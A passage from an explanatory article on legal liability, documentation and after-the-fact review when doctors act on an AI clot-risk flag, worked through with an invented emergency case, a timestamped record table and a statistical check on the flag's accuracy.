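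Suing the developer can be difficult. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks most state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, though few AI systems have. The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new product-liability law covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets a court presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

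Missing records can also count against whoever should have kept them. Berz describes an English court that viewed an injured worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements. In another case, nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, and the court refused to draw the conclusion the patient wanted. Berz concludes that a party who uses a black box may not be permitted to avoid responsibility because the system is opaque.

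### A record for the invented patient

The record should let someone who wasn't there judge the decision by what the doctor knew at the time. In this invented example, the patient arrives at 03:12 and turns out to have pneumonia.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doctor's first view | 03:12: suspects a clot, before seeing the system's output |
| Output | 03:13: "Lung clot: 80%. Based mainly on blood pressure and heart rate. Blood count missing." Software version 4.2 |
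| Information available | Blood pressure 80 and heart rate 118, both rechecked. Husband reports no black stools, recent injury or blood-thinning medicines. Ultrasound at 03:17 shows strain on the right side of the heart |
| Alternative | Scan result expected at 03:42. Hospital's threshold for treating before it: 42% |
| Reason for acting | "Clot about 90% likely after ultrasound. No sign of bleeding. Waiting 24 minutes looks more dangerous than the drug." |
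| Action | Heparin at 03:15, clot-dissolving drug at 03:18 |
| Later test result | 03:42: no clot, pneumonia. Antibiotics at 03:50. Bruising but no serious bleeding |

The software can record its output, its version and the times. The doctor only has to supply the reason for the decision, and can dictate it while a nurse gives the drug, so that keeping the record doesn't delay treatment.

The doctor shouldn't write a medical explanation for the flag if the system didn't give one. If the doctor remembers something important later, they should add it as a new entry with its own time, so nobody mistakes it for something known at 03:18.

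A decision to wait needs an equally full record. If the chance of a clot had been 30%, the entry might read: "Below the 37% threshold for a half-hour scan. Scan ordered at 03:13. Will reconsider if blood pressure falls." Staff routinely record the drugs they give, but they may not record a decision to wait, and then nobody can tell whether the delay was deliberate or an oversight.

The hospital should keep the system's log for as long as it keeps the patient's medical record. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be too short for many lawsuits, since patients in England usually have three years to start one.

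### Reviewing the decision afterwards

A named reviewer, who didn't treat the patient, could follow these steps:

1. Save the system's log within a day, before any update changes the software, and confirm the final diagnosis.
2. Give a second doctor the record up to 03:18, without the scan result, and ask whether the decision was reasonable.
3. Reveal the result and check whether the system had correct data and whether the hospital had tested it on patients like this one.
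4. Add the case to a running count of all flags, including those that doctors overrode and those that were right.
5. Report suspected faults to the manufacturer and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.
6. Tell the patient what the review found and what the hospital will change.

The second doctor shouldn't see the result because knowing it strongly affects judgement. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the care described was the same. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one in the description lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

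The doctor in the invented case would probably pass this review. The chance of a clot was well above the threshold, and the doctor had checked for bleeding. The ultrasound result was a false positive, but those are common with that test.

One wrong flag is also weak evidence of a problem with the system, because one in five flags is expected to be wrong. If 8 or more of the next 20 were wrong, the hospital should investigate, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the 80% figure were correct. It might not have to stop doctors from treating before the scan, because 12 correct flags out of 20 would put the estimated chance of a clot at 60%, above the 37% threshold.

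The decision would depend on what the other 8 patients had. If most were bleeding internally, the threshold could rise to about 71%. The hospital should then tell its doctors to scan first, and keep using the flag to call the CT team.
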